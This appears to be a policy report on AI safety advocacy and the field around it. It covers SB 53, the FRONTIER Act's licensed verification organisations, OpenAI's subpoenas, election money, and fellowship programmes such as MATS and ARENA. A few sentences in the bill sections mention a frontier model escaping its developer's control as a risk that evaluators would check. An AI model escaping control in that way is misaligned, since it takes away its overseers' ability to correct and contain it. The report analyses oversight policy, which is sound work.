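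Several important duties survived. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers can now be penalised for breaking their published safety frameworks, although the maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies, at 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer subject to the full set of duties.

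Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic had supported SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Trade associations still objected that the bill left out small developers of powerful models and could lead to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. Brookings observed in *What is California's AI safety law?* that much of the law codifies what large companies already claimed to do, and that neither OpenAI nor Google had opposed it.

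### How much the sponsors account for

The sponsors of SB 53 worked directly on the bill, so they had ample opportunity to shape it. The July amendments came three weeks after the expert report, which suggests that people were ready to turn its recommendations into legal text. However, Wiener had other help, and nobody has published the sponsors' drafts to compare with the bill.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the expert group and quotes its leaders, but mentions no sponsor. The omission is weak evidence that the sponsors had little influence, because governors have reasons to praise panels they appointed. Newsom's earlier promise to act and Wiener's earlier bill on the subject are stronger reasons to doubt the sponsors' influence. California would quite possibly have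 passed some transparency law without these three groups.

The removal of the audits also shows how little control sponsors have at the end of the process. The expert group had stressed independent evaluation and a committee had written audits into the bill, but they were taken out less than two months later. The sponsors probably helped produce a workable bill quickly and hold together a coalition that included unions, parents' groups and a frontier developer. The governor's group and what companies would tolerate shaped the final content at least as much as the sponsors did.

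SB 1047 was vetoed, but it may have helped SB 53 because it led to the expert group and made a disclosure law look moderate. Its sponsors can claim some credit for that, although they had wanted the stronger bill and had tried to prevent the veto.

Encode also claims to have been "instrumental" in rallying opposition to a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which would have threatened SB 53. It led five open letters, which together represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin was too large for any single group's letters to have decided the final vote. The letters may have mattered earlier, while senators were still undecided, but the vote total doesn't show whether they did.

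### Fathom's idea becomes a bill

Fathom's campaign for independent verification organisations (IVOs) has influenced legislation more visibly. Under its model, government sets the safety goal and licensed IVOs compete over how to check that companies meet it. A Fathom member's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, dates the model back a decade.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that included IVOs. On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Fathom helped draft language for the bill, although it publicly claims only to have "developed and championed" the IVO model and to work with policymakers on it. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce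 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The wording supports Fathom's claim to have influenced the bill. Legislators in several states would not have invented the phrase "independent verification organization" separately. An Ohio bill from December 2025 and the FRONTIER Act also share an unusual rule that lets government revoke a licence if the holder's methods become obsolete. The attack on Hugging Face gave the bill's supporters a vivid example, but it cannot explain why the bill includes IVOs, which were already in the June draft. Fathom has much better evidence for its influence than METR has for its influence on the AI Action Plan, but that evidence concerns the bill's design. It does not show that Congress would otherwise have ignored AI safety or chosen a worse method.

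### How the government would license an IVO

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. As introduced, the bill sets out this process:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days.
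2. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get problems corrected and how it would keep its methods up to date.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan is adequate.
4. Each developer hires a licensed IVO within a year of the first suitable licence, and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
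5. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO has a further seven days to judge whether that is enough.
7. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a copy with permitted redactions and a reason for each.

This would give evaluators much of what they now have to negotiate. A developer could not suppress a report, because the government would already have it. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident, whereas SB 53 does so only if someone dies or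 is injured.

An IVO would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, departed seriously from its plan or misled the government. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. A cautious IVO would therefore have a strong reason to record its concerns in writing.

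### Objections to the design

Most critics first object that developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the market for credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. The comparison is weaker because an IVO could lose its licence, but a licensing official may learn that an IVO was lenient only after something has gone wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory pooled funding, with the fund's administrator assigning the evaluators. Congress could add this to the bill and keep the rest.

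Another weakness is that few people are qualified to be evaluators, and many of them have ties to developers' staff. A strict test of independence might exclude most of the qualified applicants, while a loose one would license the same people who already work with the companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest formal training and proficiency tests in which evaluators do not always know which cases are real.

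They also object that IVOs would examine only catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect more common harms from products built on those models, such as systems that screen job applicants. All four writers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so a wider remit could bring them business. Their argument is a reasonable case for other kinds of oversight, but a less persuasive one for widening this bill, because checking a hiring system needs different skills from checking whether a model could escape its developer's control.

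The standard may be the hardest part of the bill to apply. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but no test measures whether they do. An IVO would have to weigh benefits such as possible medical advances against a small and disputed chance of disaster, and two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions. Unless the Under Secretary's rules narrow the standard, an IVO's approval will be mostly a matter of judgement.

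The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A small non-profit could hardly insure against a disaster costing billions, so without some protection only large firms might apply. But immunity would leave the licensing office as almost the only check on careless work, so the office would need enough staff and a willingness to act against the few IVOs it had licensed.

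Fathom itself wants one change to the bill, which would give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. As introduced, the bill lets an IVO recommend corrections and judge whether the developer's response is adequate, but not order the developer to do anything.

### The California versions

Newsom signed two related bills in September 2026. SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for recognition as IVOs. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

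SB 813 is much weaker than the federal bill because it does not require companies to use an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney called it a landmark law and the first of its kind in the nation, but also a voluntary framework. Its practical value depends on whether insurers, customers or later laws give companies a reason to seek verification. Connecticut's pilot programme offers one such reason by letting verified companies use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

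### Where the measures stand

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Law; the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 1, 2027 |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with no duty on developers to use an IVO |
| AB 1405 (California) | Signed; auditors must register by 2029 |
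| HB 5222 (Connecticut) | Law; pilot with up to five IVOs |
| HB 797 (Virginia) | Law; a state commission is to study IVOs |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law; yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Introduced but not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

Illinois enacted the audit requirement less than a year after California dropped it. A provision dropped in one state can therefore still pass in another, as long as other states remain free to adopt it.

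The FRONTIER Act could have taken that freedom away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* mentions industry objections to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime". The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas in which safety groups have won most of their state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that states would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI.

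On November 19 Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead alone.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version. However, the present bill expires with this Congress, so its supporters must reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. Industry groups will keep pressing for one national standard, but not all Republicans agree with them. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed the three-year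 limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaigning can expose a small organisation to unexpected legal costs. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several non-profits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and The Midas Project.

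Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, made the demand public that October. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it at home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Some of the requests concerned SB 53, which Encode was then trying to get passed. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, also denied that Musk funded the group and objected to how broadly OpenAI had asked about its contacts.

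Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's side, and he described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. It also pointed out that it had not opposed SB 53.

Encode's brief gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask about links to Musk. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's conversations with legislators about a different subject for the lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a broad subpoena takes a far larger share of the budget of a group with a handful of staff than sending one takes of OpenAI's. An organisation that plans to oppose a rich company should set aside money for lawyers and assume that a court may read its messages.

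### Election money and hidden donors

Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national regulation, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

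These early sums suggest that the opponents of strict regulation began with a large advantage, but they do not show that the money worked. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, so many candidates had reasons besides donations to promise action. A spending campaign may have more effect on legislators who never become targets, if they decide that an AI bill is not worth the trouble, though that effect would be almost impossible to measure.

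We know about Anthropic's gift to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it, but the group's other donors can stay hidden. The industry side has a similar group, Build American AI. Donors may have honest reasons for wanting privacy, especially if they work for a company whose position they oppose.

Secrecy about donors is a particular problem for safety groups, because they ask developers to be open and often accuse them of buying influence. Voters also need to know whether a developer is paying for a campaign to regulate its own industry, since the rules might burden its rivals more. A safety committee could answer most of the criticism by publishing the names of its large donors and refusing donations from anyone who insists on secrecy, though it would probably raise less money.

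### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group founded in 2023, tried to persuade Congress to pass much stricter rules. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced AI systems. No member of Congress introduced the bill, and in 2025 the center ran out of money and closed.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the center, blamed the field's donors. In a series of essays that began as an appeal for funds, Green-Lowe argued that the donors spent far too much on research and far too little on persuading politicians, so good proposals had nobody to promote them. Green-Lowe also thought grantmakers had too little political experience to judge advocacy well.

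The complaint is plausible, since a few funders with similar backgrounds have provided much of the field's money. But donors supported other advocates in the same period, including Encode, so a general dislike of advocacy cannot be the whole explanation. The center's proposal was also unusually ambitious. California's governor had rejected a less demanding bill in 2024, and the Trump administration that took office in January 2025 wanted fewer rules for AI companies. A donor who believed in advocacy could reasonably have doubted that a federal licensing agency was achievable.

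Because the center had few donors, either problem was enough to close it. A group with broader support might have lasted until the summer of 2026, when members of both parties backed a bill that would let the government suspend a dangerous model. Encode survived its defeat on SB 1047 and returned with a narrower bill, which it could show donors as a success a year later.

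## Training people and bringing them into the field

Non-profits train many of the people who work in AI safety. The usual route is a free online course, then a technical bootcamp, then a fellowship under an experienced researcher. The bootcamp and the fellowship described below each accept about one applicant in twenty. Their alumni tend to do well, but people selected this strictly might have done well without the training.

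### From a first course to a fellowship

Many newcomers start with BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, according to its *About us* page. The courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours each, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. BlueDot Impact says most people begin with an overview of where AI is heading and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity.

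BlueDot's own staff run the courses. The technical course covers how to train safer models, test them and study their internal workings. *Technical AI Safety*, a participant's summary, lists METR's approach to third-party evaluation and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among the topics, so newcomers learn about the field's main organisations early. BlueDot also gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to work in the field.

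ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp in London for people who can already program. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. Applicants took a coding test and had an interview. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. 27 people started the course and 26 finished. Afterwards they estimated how long each subject would have taken them to learn alone.

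| Week | Subject | What participants did | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | Built and trained basic networks | 2.6 weeks |
| 2 | Transformers (the networks behind chatbots) and interpretability | Built a small transformer and traced how it worked | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | Trained agents and fine-tuned language models | 3.3 weeks |
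| 4 | Evaluations | Designed tests and built AI agents | 1.3 weeks |
| 5 | Final project | Did a small research project and got careers advice | Not estimated |

ARENA's staff write most of its course material. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a new chapter on alignment for 2026, and the head teaching assistant, David Quarel, added to the reinforcement learning week. Participants estimated that they learned in four weeks what would otherwise have taken them nearly ten. One of them thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

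MATS is the largest of the research fellowships. MATS (2026) reported about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its 12-week summer 2026 programme. According to MATS, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The autumn programme lasted 10 weeks. In an appeal for donations, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. About 80 percent of the fellows who apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months are accepted.

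MATS has no common syllabus, because fellows spend most of their time on a research project. MATS's *Autumn 2026* shows that mentors' control over these projects varies. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and fellows try some for about a week before stating their preferences. A cybersecurity mentor assigns the direction, while a biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything relevant. The choice of mentors therefore largely determines what fellows learn. According to MATS's job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), staff collect views from a selection committee and advisers, then propose how to divide fellows among mentors and research agendas.

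Few people follow the whole route in order. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. Only 12 percent had done another fellowship first, and 11 percent did another afterwards. The true figures may be higher, since people are less likely to mention junior programmes.

### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the best available count, estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 400.

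To make the count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. The list covers companies, university groups and government bodies as well as non-profits. For example, it includes 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 50 people at the European AI Office.

The two totals imply growth of about 40 percent a year, which is probably too high. The trends McAleese fitted to the new data show technical staff growing by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by roughly 30 percent. Working backwards at 30 percent gives about 230 non-technical staff in 2022, more than twice the 100 McAleese counted at the time. Much of the apparent jump therefore seems to come from better counting.

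The new count leaves out some people and wrongly includes others. A researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre commented that the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups and academics who don't use the label "AI safety". The count credited a Cambridge institute with 25 people, but an employee there thought only about a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. The Berkeley researcher expected the count to be too low overall, which seems likely given how many universities now study the safety of language models.

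If McAleese's growth rates have held, the field had the equivalent of about 1,450 full-time staff by December 2026. Newer published figures are vaguer. BlueDot refers to "a few thousand" people without explaining the count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

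### Where alumni go

Training programmes often report that most of their alumni stay in the field, but they collect the evidence in very different ways.

| Source | People covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts | Survey with a 46% response rate | 30% would have taken part without a stipend |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni | Voluntary survey | Most worked at AI safety organisations |
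| MATS, 2026 | Alumni from before 2025 | Not explained in its advertisement | 80% work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA, 2026 | All 26 who finished | Survey on the last day | 6 had full-time AI safety jobs to go to |
| Clay | 647 alumni of nine fellowships | LinkedIn profiles | About 80% still in AI safety |
| BlueDot | Not stated | Not explained | 25% "land impactful roles" within six months |

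MATS had about 446 alumni around the time of its 2025 survey, so only about 28 percent seem to have replied. In its analysis of the survey, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and recommends treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and made quick judgements, partly with AI tools, so the 80 percent figure is also rough.

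Finding out what kind of employer people join is even harder. Clay found that most of those still in the field worked for non-profits, but gave no separate shares for government or academia. The text of the 2025 MATS analysis puts the share of respondents who worked at safety organisations at 50 to 80 percent or more, while its table gives 83 to 100 percent for each cohort. The table also puts at least half of every cohort at frontier developers, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes. An earlier MATS advertisement counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, RAND and METR, but gave no breakdown.

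Of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, only two published a response rate for their surveys and only one published its full cost per outcome. Only AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that the camp did this because its fundraising was going badly, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Better evidence may exist in private, but other donors and applicants cannot use it to choose between programmes.

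### What one more researcher costs

The numbers in this example are invented. A fellowship spends $3 million on 100 fellows, and a year later 80 of them work in AI safety. That looks like $37,500 for each researcher. But suppose 50 of the 100 would have been working in the field by then anyway. The fellowship has added 30 people, so the cost is:

$3,000,000 / (80 − 50) = $100,000 per additional researcher

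The result depends heavily on the 50, which is the number nobody observes.

| Fellows who would have been in the field anyway | Researchers added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | $50,000 |
| 40 | 40 | $75,000 |
| 50 | 30 | $100,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $150,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $300,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $600,000 |

In every row the fellowship could truthfully advertise that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety.

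A selective fellowship can have a high placement rate while adding few people to the field, because the applicants most likely to succeed are often those who need the least help. For example, two fellowships might each have 100 places and cost $3 million. One admits beginners. Fifty of them enter the field, but 10 would have done so anyway, so the fellowship adds 40 people at $75,000 each. The other admits the strongest applicants. Ninety of them enter the field, but 80 would have done so anyway, so it adds 10 people at $300,000 each.

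There are signs that some participants in training programmes would have entered the field without them. All six ARENA participants who had jobs lined up had received or accepted their offers before the course began, and eight of the 26 participants came from AI safety work or other fellowships. Thomas-Walters suspects that the 30 percent of MATS alumni who would have taken part unpaid would probably have entered the field anyway.

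The calculation can also make a programme look too cheap. If someone equally good would have filled half of those 30 jobs, the field has gained only 15 people, at $200,000 each. But it can also undervalue a programme, because it leaves out speed, which Kidd describes as MATS's main aim, and rare large successes. If the 50 fellows who would have joined anyway start six months earlier, the field gains 25 person-years of work. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that it almost certainly would not exist without MATS, and one result like that could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

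### Comparing fellows with the people who just missed out

Programmes could use records they already hold to help estimate their effect on participants' careers. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff, using public profiles to see who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. People close to the cutoff should be similar in ability, so a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the programme. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data. They would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

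MATS's data support the idea that people near the cutoff are similar. Information from applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. However, some rejected applicants try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. If many of them eventually get into MATS or a similar fellowship, the comparison will understate what such training achieves.

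Kidd objected to a different proposal, to admit some applicants by lottery. Mentors choose their own fellows and work unpaid, and Kidd thought giving them weaker fellows would waste their time when advanced AI might be only a few years away. That is a fair argument against a lottery, but it does not apply to looking up what past applicants did, which would not change anyone's admission.

A commenter who works with ML4Good, another bootcamp, raised a better objection. The best three people in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 together, and a comparison at the cutoff would not measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side has data on this. A comparison at the cutoff would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, though not whether the programme should exist.

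### Thousands of juniors and unfilled jobs

Some people in the field worry that it is training more beginners than it can employ. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, more than McAleese counted working in the whole field. Employers still struggle to hire. METR, for example, was short of researchers while advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard.

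Interviews by John Teichman of MATS help explain how both can be true. Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS reported that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, even talented ones, so they hired people who needed little supervision. The organisations also relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, because a bad hire would take up time they couldn't spare.

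AI is making this worse. Managers told Teichman that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written bad code, while juniors often accept it. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Models have improved quickly since then, so the shorter end of that range looks more likely.

Defenders of fellowships can reply that these programmes are the best available remedy, since a mentor who has watched someone work for three months can give the kind of recommendation employers trust, though some employers told Teichman that even three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. MATS is also starting a residency for more senior researchers, with up to 30 places a year from early 2027 (applications for the first intake closed in October). But Kidd says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Now that MATS runs three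 fellowships a year instead of two, a shortage of good mentors may limit its growth more than a shortage of money.

### Managers and policy staff

The main programmes have mostly trained researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that the field also needs people in other roles, and Żurek's review found shortages of experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people to run training programmes. Even with many fellows applying, a research organisation will have trouble growing if it has nobody to manage hiring, budgets and contracts.

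Experienced people from other industries could do much of this work, but they find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, operations and consulting. They called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Employers say they lack senior people, but they may be turning some away because nobody in the field has recommended them.

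Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs did not understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from them. They thought people learned this mainly by working in government, as the fellows placed in congressional offices do. Few of the interviews were about policy jobs, so the finding is tentative.

Training organisations have begun to respond to the charge of neglect. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship in 2025, with groups in Washington and London for the first time. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found or run organisations. These efforts weaken the charge, but a recent graduate cannot become an experienced manager in a ten-week fellowship.

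### Training staff for the companies

Critics also object that safety programmes supply workers to the companies whose products worry them. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and MATS tells applicants that fellows in its Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. The skills ARENA teaches would be just as useful for making models more capable, so it tries to choose people who are likely to work on safety.

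Clay estimated that about 4.5 percent of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. If that is roughly right, few alumni openly switch to building more powerful AI. The harder disagreement is about the people on the safety teams, whom the figure excludes. Teichman points out that only people inside a frontier developer can study how to build safeguards into its products without making them worse at other tasks. That work is necessary, but it also helps the company sell its models. Programmes could help settle the disagreement by publishing how many alumni join each company and in what role.

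Companies are also hiring established critics and advisers. Celia Ford listed several recent moves in a June 2026 issue of Hashim's newsletter. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for Google DeepMind or Anthropic's in-house institute. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, the main author of the AI Action Plan, had joined OpenAI.

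Ford compared this to officials who move between a regulator and the industry it oversees. People may soften their criticism of a company just because they hope to work there one day. That could affect a young MATS fellow as much as a famous professor. But Ford also noted that insiders get better access, that academics have bad incentives of their own, and that AI company staff have been surprisingly willing to criticise their employers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers four months later, which makes that last point less reassuring.

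Waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would reduce the problem among evaluators. A similar rule would be impractical for economists or philosophers, so non-profits and universities will have to compete for them by offering the freedom to publish whatever they find.

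## Setting the field's agenda, venues and boundaries

Non-profits and their funders have largely decided what counts as AI safety research, by listing problems, paying for work on some of them, and running the forums and offices where researchers meet. No university department or professional body defines the field.

### How a question gets onto the agenda

A list of open problems shows newcomers what established researchers want solved. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with setting much of the field's early technical agenda. The paper concentrated on accidents that badly designed systems might cause. Amodei worked at Google at the time, so company researchers have helped choose the field's problems from early on. Conferences can spread an agenda more widely. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several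 thousand AI researchers signed the principles that came out of the 2017 Asilomar meeting, and that other groups then published more than a dozen sets of their own.

Funders can set the agenda more directly, by naming the topics they will pay for in a call for proposals or the question to be answered in a prize competition, where only the entries the judges like best are paid. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. The fund chose the questions by listing the propositions it considered central. One was the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) by 2070. For each proposition, the fund gave its current position, which entrants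 could try to change, and a lower and an upper threshold for winning a prize.

Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably go unpaid, and directed entrants to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, which received 135 submissions. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a 2022 tournament on existential risks that it had not previously funded, because it wanted challenges to its own view of AI.

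Online forums affect which ideas researchers notice. Many researchers post their findings first on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits authors only once existing members trust them. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to be admitted, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

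The Foresight Institute has run two shared offices, called "AI Nodes", in San Francisco and Berlin since April 2026. Its grantees work there alongside residents on subjects such as security and decentralised AI. FutureSearch's *AI Safety Grant Donor Forecasts* also reports that Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of mathematics, singular learning theory, to neural networks, has merged into a new non-profit, Resolution. Resolution has taken up Timaeus's research agenda and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

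### How alignment became a university subject

Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, began as part of a non-profit's agenda and is now a subject of university research. Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, wrote most of the early influential articles. Both considered alignment an extremely difficult technical problem. According to Campos and Schiff, the two institutes were the source of several terms that researchers still use, including "corrigibility", an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off.

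Bostrom had discussed these ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Two years later Russell's centre at Berkeley gave the subject a base in a leading computer science department. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the field's philanthropies had later helped create a pool of about $20 million in public money at the US National Science Foundation, which funds research at ordinary universities. Students were asking for courses on alignment and forming campus groups.

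Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to see people in the field the way they might see someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students.

Researchers still use terms such as "corrigibility", which they would hardly have settled on independently, and this is good evidence that MIRI and the Oxford institute influenced later work. The two institutes deserve less credit for the recent surge of interest, which ChatGPT would probably have caused anyway. Critics complained that few members of either institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems. Much current alignment work trains chatbots on human ratings, a method that researchers at AI companies did most to develop. Universities seem to have taken the goal of alignment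 from the non-profits and many of the techniques from the companies.

### Ahmed's study of the community

In 2022, Ahmed and four colleagues began an ethnographic study of how the AI safety field produces and spreads its ideas. They started with the Future Fund and looked at who was doing AI safety work. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), they concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people worried about existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

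The study names four practices that sustain this community. Ahmed's later interviews help to explain them:

- **Online community-building.** Forums and career advice draw people in, and newcomers read the same few books, such as *Superintelligence*.
- **Forecasting.** Members put numbers on speculative questions, such as when AGI will arrive.
- **Research papers.** Authors post work without peer review, and others build on it very quickly.
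- **Prize competitions.** Funders reward work on questions the community already considers important.

Ahmed and colleagues argued that these practices reinforce one another. Community members have also taken jobs across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching public debate despite outside criticism. Ahmed and colleagues mainly warned that the community's moral convictions are closely tied to its claims to knowledge, which officials should understand when they weigh its advice.

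The study's starting point limits what it can show about uniformity, because researchers who begin with one funder's grants are likely to find people who know each other and agree. Some of Ahmed's own examples also suggest that the field's money reaches people who don't share its beliefs. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to buy time off teaching and thought of them as ordinary grants. Ahmed criticised these professors for not asking what the money was meant to promote. Other people told Ahmed that they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community.

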